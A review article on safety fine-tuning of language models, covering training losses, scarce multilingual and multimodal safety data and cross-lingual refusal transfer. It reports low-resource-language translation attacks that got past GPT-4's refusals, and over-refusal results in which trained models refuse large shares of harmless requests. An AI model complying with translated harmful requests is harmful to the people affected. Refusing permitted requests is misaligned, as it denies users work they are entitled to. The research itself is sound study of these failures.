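# Scarce safety data and the cost of full fine-tuning in the safety alignment of large models

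## What safety fine-tuning is and what it needs

Safety fine-tuning means training an existing language model further so that it answers harmful requests safely, usually by refusing. Developers do this because models learn from web text, some of which explains how to defraud people or break into houses, and without further training a model will often repeat such explanations to anyone who asks. The training needs safety data, which consists of harmful requests, each paired with either a safe answer or one preferred and one rejected answer. It also needs computing power, since a large model has billions of adjustable numbers. Papers from 2026 describe both needs as bottlenecks, and much recent work aims to reduce one or the other.

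### From pretrained model to assistant

A language model starts with pretraining, in which a training program runs through a very large body of text and adjusts the model until it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) well. The Olmo 3 models are a convenient example because the Allen Institute for AI published the data and intermediate versions for every stage of their training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. After a question, it may write an answer or five more questions.

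Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In Olmo 3, it starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to copy example answers. The model then learns from pairs of better and worse answers through direct preference optimization (DPO). Finally, in reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers and is trained to favor those that score well. Safety has no separate stage, but safety prompts make up 110,295 of the 2,152,112 supervised prompts for the Instruct version, about 5%, and 26,671 of the 259,922 DPO prompts, about 10%. The rest cover chat, mathematics, code, science and other areas.

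Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested the 7-billion-weight version on SORRY-Bench, a collection of harmful requests. The base model's answers were unsafe in 39.0% of cases, compared with 3.0% after supervised fine-tuning and 3.9% for the final model. Nearly all of the improvement came with supervised fine-tuning, and Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, found a similar pattern in several model families. These results don't show how much of the improvement is due to the 5% of prompts that concern safety, because the stage trains on all its data at once.

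Later training stages can weaken refusals again. Latif and colleagues found that DPO raised the unsafe rate. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) also reports an increase on other tests, and it identifies samples in Olmo's public post-training data that teach a model to comply with unsafe requests. But in the results from Ettinger and colleagues, the 7-billion-weight model's safety score barely changed after DPO (from 89.5 to 89.9) and dropped only after reinforcement learning, to 87.6. The stage that reduces safety seems to depend partly on the test.

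### What the model trains on

A supervised example consists of a request and one answer to copy. The request might be "How can I read my flatmate's messages without her noticing?" and the answer "I can't help you read someone's messages in secret. If something is wrong between you, I can help you work out what to say to her." Training lowers a number, the loss, which for this example is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

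Here $x$ is the request, $y$ is the answer, $y_t$ is its $t$-th token, and $\theta$ is the model's weights, the numbers adjusted in training. The loss is small when the model gives a high probability to each token of the refusal in turn. Only the answer's tokens count, because the model doesn't need to learn to write the request. The formula contains no bad answer, so the model learns what to avoid only indirectly.

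A DPO example supplies the bad answer too. For the same request, the preferred answer could be the refusal above, and the rejected one could begin "Wait until she leaves her phone unlocked, then". Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived this loss for such a pair:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log r_w - \log r_l)\big), \qquad r_w = \frac{p_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{p_0(y_w \mid x)}, \quad r_l = \frac{p_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{p_0(y_l \mid x)}$$

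The preferred answer is $y_w$ and the rejected one is $y_l$. $p_\theta$ is the probability of an answer under the model in training, and $p_0$ is its probability under a frozen copy from before this stage. The ratios $r_w$ and $r_l$ are how many times more likely each answer has become. $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and the constant $\beta$ governs how closely the model stays to the frozen copy. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely, relative to the frozen copy, and the rejected answer becomes less likely. At the start both ratios are 1 and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. If training makes a preferred refusal ten times as likely as before and the rejected answer a tenth as likely, the loss drops to about 0.49 with $\beta$ at 0.1, the value Neuwinger and colleagues used. Pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order get the largest updates. The loss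 depends only on how the two ratios compare, so it also falls when both answers become less likely, as long as the rejected one's probability falls by a larger factor.

The source of the preferred refusals affects the results of safety fine-tuning. *Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared two sources for a small Chinese-English model. For a request about making a computer virus, one refusal was a stock apology written by a person, and the other was produced by the model itself when instructed to refuse. The model assigned low probability to the human-written text, and training towards it made the model refuse too often and forget other skills. Training towards the model's own refusals caused neither problem.

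Neuwinger and colleagues also built their pairs for the open model Apertus from the model's own answers. They sampled three answers to each harmful request and kept a pair only if the model had both refused and complied. After supervised fine-tuning, the model never complied with most of the harmful requests, so those requests produced no pairs. Of the 58,272 pairs, 5,088 concern harmful requests. In the other 53,184, the request is harmless and a helpful answer is preferred to a refusal. A DPO stage on safety data can therefore mainly train a model not to refuse harmless requests.

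Reinforcement learning with a safety reward is the third route. It needs requests but no written answers. The model responds to each request, a scoring procedure grades the response, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely, normally with a penalty for drifting far from the starting model. Latif and colleagues designed a reward that runs from 0 to 1. On a harmful request, a clean refusal scores 1 and full compliance 0, while on a harmless request, a fully helpful answer scores 1 and a refusal 0. A model that refused everything would average 0.5 on a training set with equal numbers of both.

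None of the training methods is clearly best. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, compared plain supervised fine-tuning, a variant with written-out reasoning, and a preference method related to DPO on three models of eight or nine billion weights. They wanted refusals that do not depend on a few fragile components, do not reduce general ability, and can be corrected with small edits. No method achieved all three.

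### Weights, neurons and gradients

A language model is a stack of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by tables of weights (matrices) and passes the result to the next layer. In the feed-forward part of a layer, each column of a matrix produces one output number. This column is called a neuron, and the size of its output on a given text is its activation. Researchers compare activations on harmful and harmless requests to look for safety neurons, which are neurons tied to refusal.

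To lower the loss, the training program computes a gradient: for every weight, how steeply the loss would change if that weight rose a little. Then it moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. In its simplest form the step is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,(m \odot \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L})$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}$ the gradient, and $m$ a list of ones and zeros, one for each weight, that multiplies the gradient entry by entry. Full fine-tuning sets every entry of $m$ to 1, so any weight may change. A sparse update sets nearly all of them to 0. Shi, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *One Anchor for All*, do this with vision-language models, which take in images and text and answer in text; they leave about 0.03% of the weights free to move, three in ten thousand. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes all the existing weights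 and trains small new matrices alongside them. Sparse updates and LoRA both count as parameter-efficient fine-tuning.

Updating fewer weights can reduce both the compute needed for fine-tuning and the damage to unrelated abilities, but it does not guarantee either. Training still runs the whole model on every example, and a small change to the wrong weights can do a lot of harm.

### Attack success, over-refusal and general ability

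Researchers usually measure safety by the attack success rate, the percentage of harmful requests that a model answers unsafely. The "attack" may be a prompt written to trick the model or just a plain request. They measure over-refusal, where a model refuses harmless requests, with questions that sound dangerous but are not. To check general ability, they run standard exams such as MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge) and GSM8K (school mathematics) before and after the safety training, and they call any loss the safety tax.

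A model can reach an attack success rate of 0% by refusing every request, including harmless ones. When Neuwinger and colleagues tested OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B on translated harmful requests, they measured attack success of 0.5% or less, but the model also refused 32% of the matched harmless requests in one test set and 45% in another. Those refusal rates are probably too high, since human raters agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels they checked.

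The same group's training runs on Llama-3.1-8B, a released assistant model from Meta, show why one column is not enough. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Attack success, many languages | Refusal of matched harmless requests | Refusal on OR-Bench | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 15.9 | 4.5 | 4.6 | 72.0 | 84.0 |
| After supervised safety fine-tuning | 1.7 | 14.1 | 35.7 | 65.2 | 67.9 |
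| After DPO as well | 2.0 | 5.3 | 24.8 | 63.6 | 68.5 |

The large drop in attack success came with losses elsewhere. After supervised fine-tuning, the model refuses over a third of OR-Bench, an English test of over-refusal, and scores 16 points lower in school mathematics. DPO reverses much of the over-refusal but recovers almost none of the mathematics loss. The group suspects that the general-purpose data in the mix caused part of that loss. Some of the refusals may also be justified, since the group's own judge rated about a fifth of the OR-Bench prompts as harmful. In another model, Apertus-8B, the same supervised training reduced over-refusal, with the refusal rate on OR-Bench falling from 82.6% to 27.4%.

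Missing answers can also make a model look safer than it is. In one test by Latif and colleagues, VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, produced a final answer to only 63.8% of the prompts, and 18.3% of those answers were unsafe. Counting the missing answers as safe would lower the unsafe rate to 11.7%.

A model can do well on refusal and over-refusal even when its refusals are hardly readable. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), a model trained in Hausa with supervised fine-tuning and DPO refused every harmful prompt and only 11% of the harmless ones, but 94–95% of the refusals were in poor Hausa. The paper's explanation fits the DPO formula, which compares two answers without requiring either to be well written.

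### Who decides what counts as unsafe

With thousands of answers to grade, researchers usually use another model, called the judge, to grade them. Some use a general chat model, and others use a guard model, which is a classifier that labels requests or answers as safe or unsafe. The choice of judge affects the results. When *MUSE* (2026) ran two judges on the same 190 conversation turns, GPT-4o marked 12.1% as compliance with a harmful request, while GPT-5.2 marked 4.7%.

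*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) is more critical of automatic judges. It checked four of them against 6,642 human labels on answers that various attacks had drawn from models, and on a balanced set the judges did little better than chance. Pooling their verdicts did not help, because they tended to make the same mistakes. However, the humans labelled only answers that an automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, so the sample largely lacks plain refusals, which are easy to judge. The judges would score better on a full set of answers. Even so, *ShallowDefend* (2026) found only moderate agreement between judges on individual answers, and it warns against treating any single judge's attack success rate as the truth.

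Large before-and-after differences seem to remain when a different judge grades the answers. When Neuwinger and colleagues regraded a sample of 5,000 answers with two other judges, these agreed with the main judge on only 71% and 74% of the answers to harmful prompts. But supervised fine-tuning still reduced Llama's attack success by 10.3 and 17.4 points under the other two judges, compared with 14.2 under the main one. A much smaller effect, the gap between English and translated requests for Apertus, changed sign under one of the other two. Percentages from papers with different judges are not comparable, and a difference of two or three points under a single judge is weak evidence.

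### The two obstacles

Shi and colleagues describe the difficulty as "the scarcity of safety data and high fine-tuning costs". In *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, Liang, Wang and Wang (2026) call existing multilingual training methods "computationally expensive and dependent on scarce multilingual safety data". Both groups mention these obstacles while presenting their own remedies.

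Shi and colleagues say that safety data covers too few languages, visual scenarios and kinds of harm. Liang and colleagues say that it is scarce in low-resource languages, which have little digital text available for training. Safety data cannot be scarce in general, since Olmo 3's 110,295 supervised safety prompts came from three public collections.

Scarce safety data and expensive fine-tuning are separate problems. A language may have no safety data even if training on such data would be cheap. Machine translation of harmful requests eases the shortage, but the extra examples don't make a large model cheaper to retrain and may raise the cost. A low-rank adapter may make training cheaper, though it adds no examples. The problems are connected because a safety run may also need general data to protect the model's other abilities. Neuwinger and colleagues gave general instruction data 73.5%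 of the weight in their supervised mix for this reason, so a safety run can cost far more than its safety examples alone would suggest.

To test whether scarce safety data limits alignment, researchers need to vary the data while keeping the training method fixed. To test how much time and memory full fine-tuning takes, they need to record both while varying how many weights they train on the same data. An experiment that tunes a few neurons on English data alone, and compares the result only with the untouched model, changes both the data and the number of trained weights. Separating their effects also requires a run that trains every weight on the same English data.

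## Why safety data is scarce outside English

English has several public collections of safety data, while most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages have none. Researchers have worked mainly on English. *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* (Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 207 studies and found only 18 that meaningfully evaluated low-resource languages. Coverage is also uneven among the languages that do get attention. *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 43 studies whose data sets cover 111 languages. Chinese appears in 22 of the data sets and French in 19, while Burmese appears in one. About 90% of the data sets include a language from the best-resourced of six classes, and fewer than 8% include one from the lowest, whose languages have almost no digital text.

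Safety data is scarce outside English partly because it has received little attention, and partly because it is harder to produce than ordinary training text. Someone has to write harmful requests in the language or translate them so that they remain harmful.

### Writers and annotators

The most direct way to get safety data in a language is to pay native speakers to write it. Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024), in *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, did this for English, Hindi, French, Spanish, Russian, Arabic, Serbian and Filipino. The writers worked from a list of harm types, and for each request they supplied an English translation and marked the harm as global or local. "How do I hire a hitman?" counts as global, since people everywhere would recognize the harm. One local example, from Russian, contains an ethnic slur that an outsider might not know.

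This effort produced about 900 requests per language, which the researchers considered too few for supervised fine-tuning, and the requests had no answers. So they picked 100 per language, used a language model to write variations, collected answers from two models and used GPT-4 to choose the better one, which produced 5,457 training examples. Handwritten requests were scarce even in Hindi and Spanish, which have hundreds of millions of speakers, because each one takes time from someone who is willing and paid to write it.

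Qualified annotators are also hard to find for smaller languages. In *The Annotation Scarcity Paradox in Low-Resource NLP Evaluation*, Marivate (2026) argues that judging whether an answer is safe takes deep knowledge of a language and its culture, and that for many languages very few people have it. Some early projects had only one annotator per language. Of 2,144 African languages, Marivate counts at least 150 with a speech recognition system, 64 in a major text benchmark and 20 covered by a regional language model.

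Recruitment can also be slow because researchers on earlier projects often asked communities for a lot of annotation work and gave them little money, credit or control in return. Some communities now want to own their language data and decide who may use it. Marivate supports such arrangements but acknowledges that they take time and trust to set up, which limits how fast a data set can grow.

People who write or label harmful text have to read a lot of it. Marivate describes how AI companies outsource filtering and feedback work to underpaid workers in regions such as Africa, and the psychological harm this work causes. The account contains no measurements, so it doesn't show how much the harm reduces the supply of data. In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) built safety data for four African languages. To limit exposure,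 they did all the annotation themselves, with a tool made for handling harmful text. This spares outside workers, but the data can grow only as fast as the researchers can write it.

### What machine translation loses

Translating English safety data by machine is much cheaper, and it is still the main way to build data sets for other languages, according to Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*. The quality can be very poor. In *LinguaSafe*, Ning, Gu and colleagues (2025) checked samples of harmful requests that a language model had translated, and found errors in 71% of the Bengali translations and 36% of the Malay ones. They then had a model assess each translation against the needs of a safety test, such as whether the harmful intent had survived, and rewrite the weak ones. This reduced the error rates to 12% and 3%, but they still had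 human annotators review and correct the output, which again requires people who know the language.

A translation error can do more damage in safety data than in ordinary text. If translation turns a slang name for a drug into the everyday word it came from, the request containing it becomes harmless. A model trained on that request paired with a refusal then learns to refuse a harmless question. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a study in which harms that combine several elements changed meaning in translation, so safety systems missed them.

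Even a perfect translation keeps the setting of the original. A request for help in forging a Social Security card is still about an American document when it is translated into Hausa. Harms common among Hausa speakers may have no English counterpart to translate. For example, in a test that Lemofouet and colleagues recount, GPT-OSS-20B's answers in Hausa described toxic local products as safe for humans. A translated English data set would probably not mention these products. Native text also seems to be a harder test. Ning and colleagues cite earlier work in which naturally occurring prompts drew more toxic output from models than translated prompts did.

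The effect of translated data on training depends on how carefully people translate and filter it. In Singapore, the developers of a content filter found that plain translated data made the filter perform worse. In Hindi, another group carefully translated preference data and removed the bad examples. Training on 40,000 of the remaining examples worked at least as well as training on 200,000 unfiltered ones. A third group found that, for most low-resource languages, translating a text into English and then checking it for toxicity worked better than using a multilingual classifier. Lemofouet and colleagues report all three results. They suggest that translation is more useful for filtering what users write than for producing new training data, though the studies differ too much for a direct comparison.

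Language models can also write requests directly in the target language, although some of them refuse to produce harmful text.

### Data that companies keep private

These counts cover only public data. Meta, for example, released the chat version of Llama 2 without disclosing which languages its safety data covered or where the data came from, as *The Language Barrier* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2024) points out. A large company can hire native speakers in dozens of languages and never publish what they write, so the shortage of public data doesn't prove that the leading laboratories have the same shortage.

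Testing a company's product also does not establish whether its model lacks safety training data in a given language. A chatbot usually combines a model with separate classifiers that block some requests and answers. The Frontier Model Forum, the AI laboratories' industry body, writes in its issue brief *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) that it is unclear whether weaker safety outside English comes from the model, the classifiers or both. If a product answers a harmful request in Amharic, the cause may be missing training data or a classifier that works poorly in Amharic. The shortage of public data mainly constrains researchers and developers who have no private data.

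### The public data sets

These four multilingual sets contain harmful requests for testing models:

| Data set | Size | Languages | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSafety | 28,000, or 2,800 per language | 10 | Translated from English |
| MultiJail | About 3,000 | 10 | Translated from English |
| Aya Red-teaming | About 900 per language | 8 | Written by native speakers |
| LinguaSafe | 45,000 | 12 | Part translated, part adapted to the culture, part native |

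Ning and colleagues say MultiJail was machine-translated, while Krasnodębska and colleagues list it among the data sets translated by hand. LinguaSafe is the largest of the four, but only two of its languages, Bengali and Malay, count as low-resource, and both have many millions of speakers.

PolyGuardPrompts instead tests guard models, and it belongs to a project that covers 17 languages. It combines real conversations between people and chatbots with machine translations that people checked. PolygloToxicityPrompts has 425,000 naturally occurring prompts in 17 languages, far more than any set in the table, but it measures whether a model produces toxic text.

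Test sets such as XSafety don't solve the shortage of training data. If developers train a model on XSafety's requests, its score no longer shows how it handles new ones. The requests also come without safe answers to learn from, so someone still has to write or generate them. Most safety research beyond English stops at testing. In the review by Krasnodębska and colleagues, 86% of the studies benchmarked existing models, while only about a quarter proposed a way to make them safer.

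Some larger training sets exist, mostly for guard models. CultureGuard used language models to generate 386,000 examples in nine languages, including Hindi and Thai, and native speakers validated them. SEALSBench contains 266,000 local and translated prompts from Southeast Asia. Guard models learn from labels, which don't give an assistant good answers to copy. One exception is a Tibetan collection that covers every stage of training, from pretraining to safety.

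African languages are among those with the least safety data. Lemofouet and colleagues searched three databases for work on safety in low-resource languages, found about 1,500 papers and narrowed them to 50, partly with a language model. They name just three African benchmarks. LSR tests whether refusals weaken in Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Igala. UbuntuGuard tests models against safety policies written for African settings, and Uhura is mainly about truthfulness and science questions. They also report that researchers have rarely tested the newer, cheaper training methods on African languages. Since they searched only for studies in English, they may have missed local work.

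### How far English safety training carries over

The shortage matters because, in early tests, a model that had learned to refuse harmful requests in English did not always refuse them in other languages. In 2023, researchers used ordinary translation software to translate harmful English requests into low-resource languages and sent them to GPT-4. An attacker who tried several of these languages for each request would have succeeded with 79% of the requests, and one who used only Zulu with a little over 50%. In English, less than 1% succeeded. GPT-4 is now an old model, and the gap between English and other languages varies greatly among current models.

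Shen and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-4 a year later. Harmful answers made up 0–2% of its relevant answers in nine high-resource languages and 25–38% in nine low-resource ones. Many of the other answers in the low-resource languages were nonsense or off-topic, including 35% in Kamba, a Kenyan language.

More recent results suggest that safety declines gradually as a language's resources decrease. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, sent the same harmful requests to Qwen2.5-14B, an open model, in five languages. The model complied with 4.9% in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 61.5% in Yoruba, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. These rates include every answer that was not a refusal, so some of the compliance may be useless text. In Belarusian, only about 16% of the answers counted as successful attacks. Tajik had the highest compliance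 rate even though its speakers can largely understand Persian, a much better-resourced language. Unlike Persian, though, Tajik is written in the Cyrillic alphabet.

A model may fail to refuse a harmful request because it doesn't understand the request, or because it understands but doesn't connect it with refusing. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) offers some evidence from models that can call a tool to carry out a request. In English, the models called the tool for 97.2% of harmless requests and 61.7% of harmful ones. In Igbo, the figures were 93.7% and 92.2%, so the models hardly distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. They probably understood roughly what the user wanted in Igbo, since they called the tool for harmless requests nearly as often as in English. But calling a tool takes less understanding than recognizing harm,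 and a model that called the tool for every request would get a similar result.

In August 2026, Oppong and colleagues published a study that looks for the missing connection inside the model. They machine-translated English requests from Do-Not-Answer, a safety test, into Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected the translations and then rewrote each one to suit the local culture while keeping the harmful intent. The researchers ran the resulting pairs of literal and localized requests through several open models with seven or eight billion weights.

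As a model reads a request, each layer produces a list of numbers, called its hidden state. The researchers averaged the hidden states for harmful English requests and subtracted the average for harmless ones. The difference, $r_{\text{en}}$, is the direction in which harmful content moves the model's state in English. They computed the same difference, $r_{\ell}$, for each African language $\ell$, and then measured how much of the English movement it retained:

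$$\text{retained signal} = \frac{r_{\text{en}} \cdot r_{\ell}}{r_{\text{en}} \cdot r_{\text{en}}} \times 100\%$$

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The value is 100% if harmful requests in the other language move the state just as far in the English direction, 0% if they don't move it in that direction at all, and negative if they move it the opposite way. For literal translations, the percentages at a middle layer were:

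| Model | Amharic | Hausa | Swahili | Twi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 2.1 | −0.6 | −7.4 | 3.7 |
| Llama | −7.4 | −1.6 | 27.3 | 5.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | −1.2 | 1.0 | −1.1 | 8.6 |

Eleven of the twelve values are below 10%, and six are negative. Only Swahili in Llama kept a substantial part of the English signal. The localized requests gave similar results, so unfamiliar cultural references can't be the main reason for the loss. The models also rarely began a standard refusal, with the usual refusal phrases having an average probability of about 1%.

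Oppong and colleagues calculate $r_{\text{en}}$, which they call the refusal direction, by comparing two kinds of requests, without using any refusals. Their figures suggest that it predicts refusal poorly, at least across these four languages. Hausa retained almost none of the English signal, yet its refusal probability was 3.6%, compared with about 0.2% for each of the other three. The researchers acknowledge that larger models may behave differently and that their evidence is correlational. They also note that the models break Amharic words into many small pieces, which may distort the hidden states before safety plays any role. Finally, the study has no comparison language with moderate resources and proper safety training, because the researchers knew of no model of this size that would provide one, so they can't fully distinguish a failure to transfer English safety training from the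 absence of any safety training in the language.

In one example, Mistral understood a harmful Swahili request and complied in fluent, correct Swahili instead of refusing. In other cases, the models repeated the prompt, switched languages or, in Twi, inserted Bible verses. These two kinds of failure probably need different remedies.

### Pretraining as the rival explanation

Shen and colleagues proposed that the problem is too little pretraining text in these languages, rather than too little safety data. Without enough of that text, they argued, later safety training has little to build on. Most of the transfer studies that Lemofouet and colleagues reviewed support this explanation.

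The evidence comes from an experiment by Shen and colleagues with the 7-billion-weight Llama 2. They machine-translated an English set of preferred and rejected answers into other languages, fine-tuned the base model on the result, and then applied reinforcement learning. They tested the trained model in five high-resource and five low-resource languages, and also tested Meta's own chat version. The table shows the percentage of relevant answers that were harmful.

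| Version of Llama 2 | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 77.4 | 80.4 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 57.4 | 70.6 |
| After reinforcement learning as well | 66.0 | 78.0 |
| Meta's chat version | 35.6 | 57.0 |

The base model was about equally unsafe in both groups, and the gap appeared during safety training. The training data had the same amount of text in each language, so Shen and colleagues concluded that an imbalance in safety data couldn't be the cause. Supervised fine-tuning on data from a single low-resource language didn't help, even in low-resource languages.

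Reinforcement learning made the fine-tuned model worse in both high-resource and low-resource languages. The researchers traced this to the reward model, a second model that learns from pairs of answers to score new ones. It picked the safer answer in a pair 63.3% of the time in high-resource languages and 49.4% in low-resource ones. Guessing would give 50%, so the reward model provides no useful signal for reinforcement learning in low-resource languages.

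Both the pretraining explanation and bad translation fit these results. Each language had the same amount of data, but the quality probably differed. If translation into Igbo or Kamba blurs the difference between a safe and an unsafe answer, a reward model can't learn that difference from the translated data, however much of the language was in its pretraining data. The error rates that Ning and colleagues found in Bengali, with a later translation system, make this a serious possibility. Translation also affected the measurements, because the researchers translated the model's answers back into English before GPT-4 graded them. After supervised fine-tuning, only 28% of the answers in low-resource languages were relevant, so the harmful rates for those languages are based on a small part of the output.

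Shen and colleagues also tested the pretraining explanation more directly. They gave the same supervised fine-tuning to ALMA, a version of Llama 2 with additional pretraining on multilingual text. The additional pretraining lowered the harmful rate by 2.4 points in both groups of languages, from 70.6% to 68.2% in low-resource languages and from 57.4% to 55.0% in high-resource ones, so the gap did not narrow. This is weak evidence for the explanation, although much more low-resource text might have had a different effect.

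Lucas and colleagues (2026) defend the pretraining explanation and report that reward models score 49–50% in low-resource languages. That figure comes mainly from Shen and colleagues, so it is not independent confirmation, and Lucas and colleagues ask for a replication.

One experiment tested 20 guard models on harmful content in 50 English dialects. Average accuracy was 82.8% in Standard American English and 67.1% across the dialects. Fine-tuning on dialect data reduced the average gap to 0.2 points or less, as one would expect if the main problem was missing safety data. For six dialects, the models still missed harmful content 5.6 to 6.4 points more often, which the researchers attribute to pretraining. English dialects share most of their vocabulary with text that is common in the models' training data, so the experiment is weak evidence about languages such as Twi or Tajik.

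Multilingual guard models provide better evidence that pretraining plays a role. In *CREST*, Bansal and Mishra (2025) trained a small guard model on 13 high-resource languages and tested it on about a hundred. Languages similar to the 13 benefited most. Distant low-resource languages benefited less, which the researchers attribute partly to how little of them the model saw in pretraining. Because the training included no safety data in these languages, the result shows that pretraining affects transfer, but not what such data would have achieved.

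### What more safety data would do

The two explanations predict different results. Suppose researchers collected 10,000 safety examples from native speakers of Twi and fine-tuned an existing model on them. If missing safety data is the bottleneck, attack success in Twi should fall about as much as it would in English with similar data, and a reward model trained on native answer pairs should do clearly better than chance. If pretraining is the bottleneck, attack success and the reward model's accuracy should barely change, but the same 10,000 examples should work far better after the model has trained on a large amount of ordinary Twi text.

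No experiment described here makes this exact comparison. Shen and colleagues used languages with little pretraining text, but their safety data was machine-translated. Aakanksha and colleagues had better data, built from requests written by native speakers, but their base model already supported the languages they studied. They mixed their 5,457 safety examples with about 30,000 general ones and fine-tuned Aya 23, an open multilingual model. Harmful answers fell by 72% in Hindi and 79% in Arabic, compared with 32% in French. More safety data can therefore help a lot in languages with reasonable pretraining, and it may help most where the model had little of it before. Human raters found about twice as many harmful answers as GPT-4 did, but by both measures the number fell by around half or more after training.

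The Hausa model from the previous section comes closer to the missing test. It learned when to refuse, which counts against a strict version of the pretraining explanation, in which safety training can't work in such languages. It wrote its refusals in poor Hausa, as the pretraining explanation would predict, but the shortage of good Hausa in the safety data could also be responsible.

Lucas and colleagues name a few results that would prove them wrong, including a reward model trained only on high-resource languages that does equally well in low-resource ones, and ordinary reinforcement learning on translated data that reduces harm as much as safety context distillation. The reported reductions from safety context distillation are 78–89%. Lucas and colleagues present the method as a change to pretraining, but Aakanksha and colleagues describe it as using synthetic data to pass on a stronger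 model's refusals. If the second description is right, the large reductions are evidence that more safety data works.

The fluent Swahili answer from Mistral fits neither prediction well. If a model already understands a language and already refuses in English, it may need only a few examples to connect the two, or perhaps none in the target language. In some models this could be true of Swahili but not Twi, so one answer is unlikely to fit all low-resource languages.

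Training on ordinary text also creates a need for safety data. Lemofouet and colleagues report that fine-tuning a safe model on a new language can weaken its refusals, even if the new text is harmless. A developer who improves a model's Twi with ordinary text would therefore have to recheck its refusals and may need safety examples to restore them.

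## Why safety data is scarce for images, sound and video

Teaching a language model to read images can weaken its refusals, much as fine-tuning it on a new language can. *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (Zong, Bohdal and colleagues, 2024) compared LLaVA-1.5, an early open vision-language model, with Vicuna, the text-only model it was built on. Vicuna failed to refuse 9.5% of unsafe text-only questions, while LLaVA failed to refuse 26.5%. A guard model found 247 harmful examples in LLaVA's training data, but removing them and retraining the model lowered its failure rate only to 22.5%, so they explained only part of the increase. A vision-language model may therefore need new safety data even for plain text, and it needs more for requests that include an image.

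### Harm in the image, the words or the combination

A text request can be harmful only through its words, but a request with an image can be harmful because of the image, the words, or only the combination of the two. For example, *VLSBench* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) pairs a picture of drugs and syringes with a question about getting fast results "with this equipment". The question is harmless by itself, and if the picture showed a rowing machine, the right answer would be a training plan. With the syringes, it becomes a question about how to get a quick effect from drugs, and the right answer is a warning or a refusal. A model has to use the picture to tell these requests apart, but if it refuses whenever it sees a syringe, it will also turn away a nurse who asks how to dispose of one.

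To teach the difference, a data set needs the same question paired with both images and a different answer for each. Labels for the source of the risk also help, because a model can give the right answer for the wrong reason. *EviSafe* (Li and Liu, 2026) uses eight labels. Four cover risk from the user's words, writing visible in the image, an object or a whole scene. Two cover risk from the user's words combined with either visible writing or an object. The last two cover requests that only look dangerous and cases with too little evidence to decide.

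Such labels take work to produce. Li and Liu started with 9,399 public records and first had to decide how a model should respond to each. They combined the original labels with the judgments of two models and reviewed disputed cases, but 302 records remained unresolved. The finished set of 1,181 scenarios is for testing, so it doesn't add to the supply of training data.

### How the combinations multiply

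To fill all the gaps that Shi and colleagues list, a developer has to multiply. Take 10 languages, 3 input types (text, text with an image, and speech) and 12 harm categories, with 100 examples of each combination:

$$10 \times 3 \times 12 \times 100 = 36{,}000$$

This estimate still counts all image requests as one type. With 100 examples for each of the three places where the harm can lie, image requests would need 36,000 examples, bringing the total to 60,000. Adding a matched harmless request for every harmful one would double the total.

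The calculation makes the overly pessimistic assumption that training a model on one combination does not help it with the others. Zong and colleagues trained LLaVA on 500 safety images, none about privacy, and its attack success rate on harmful privacy images still fell to zero. If training carries over between harm categories, a developer does not need examples of every combination. Training carries over unevenly between languages, and the evidence is mixed on whether it carries over between text and images.

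### Images that are hard to obtain

Researchers can write almost any harmful sentence themselves, but they can't always obtain a harmful image. In many countries it is a crime to possess sexual images of children, so researchers can't collect them to train a model to refuse them. Hu and colleagues reviewed their images to keep such material out. They took real photographs only from existing open data sets, kept to the licenses and limited their data set to academic use, so companies can't use it for their products. Their images are also mild. Two automatic detectors for explicit images flagged none of them, although 15% of the examples belong to a category called "erotic". Mild images work well for testing harmful combinations, but researchers can learn little from them about how a model handles explicit images.

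*Self-adaptive Dataset Construction for Real-World Multimodal Safety Scenarios* (Qu, Li and colleagues, 2025) used only real photographs and texts that are each safe on their own. The resulting dataset doesn't cover some risks, such as gambling and drugs, that arise only when the image or the words contain unsafe content.

Real images can also expose private information. Privacy is a small category in the newer datasets, with 107 of the 35,610 examples that Qu and colleagues collected and 689 of the 53,101 in *ContraSafe-VL* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). A shortage of images that researchers are allowed to use could explain these counts, but neither group gives this reason.

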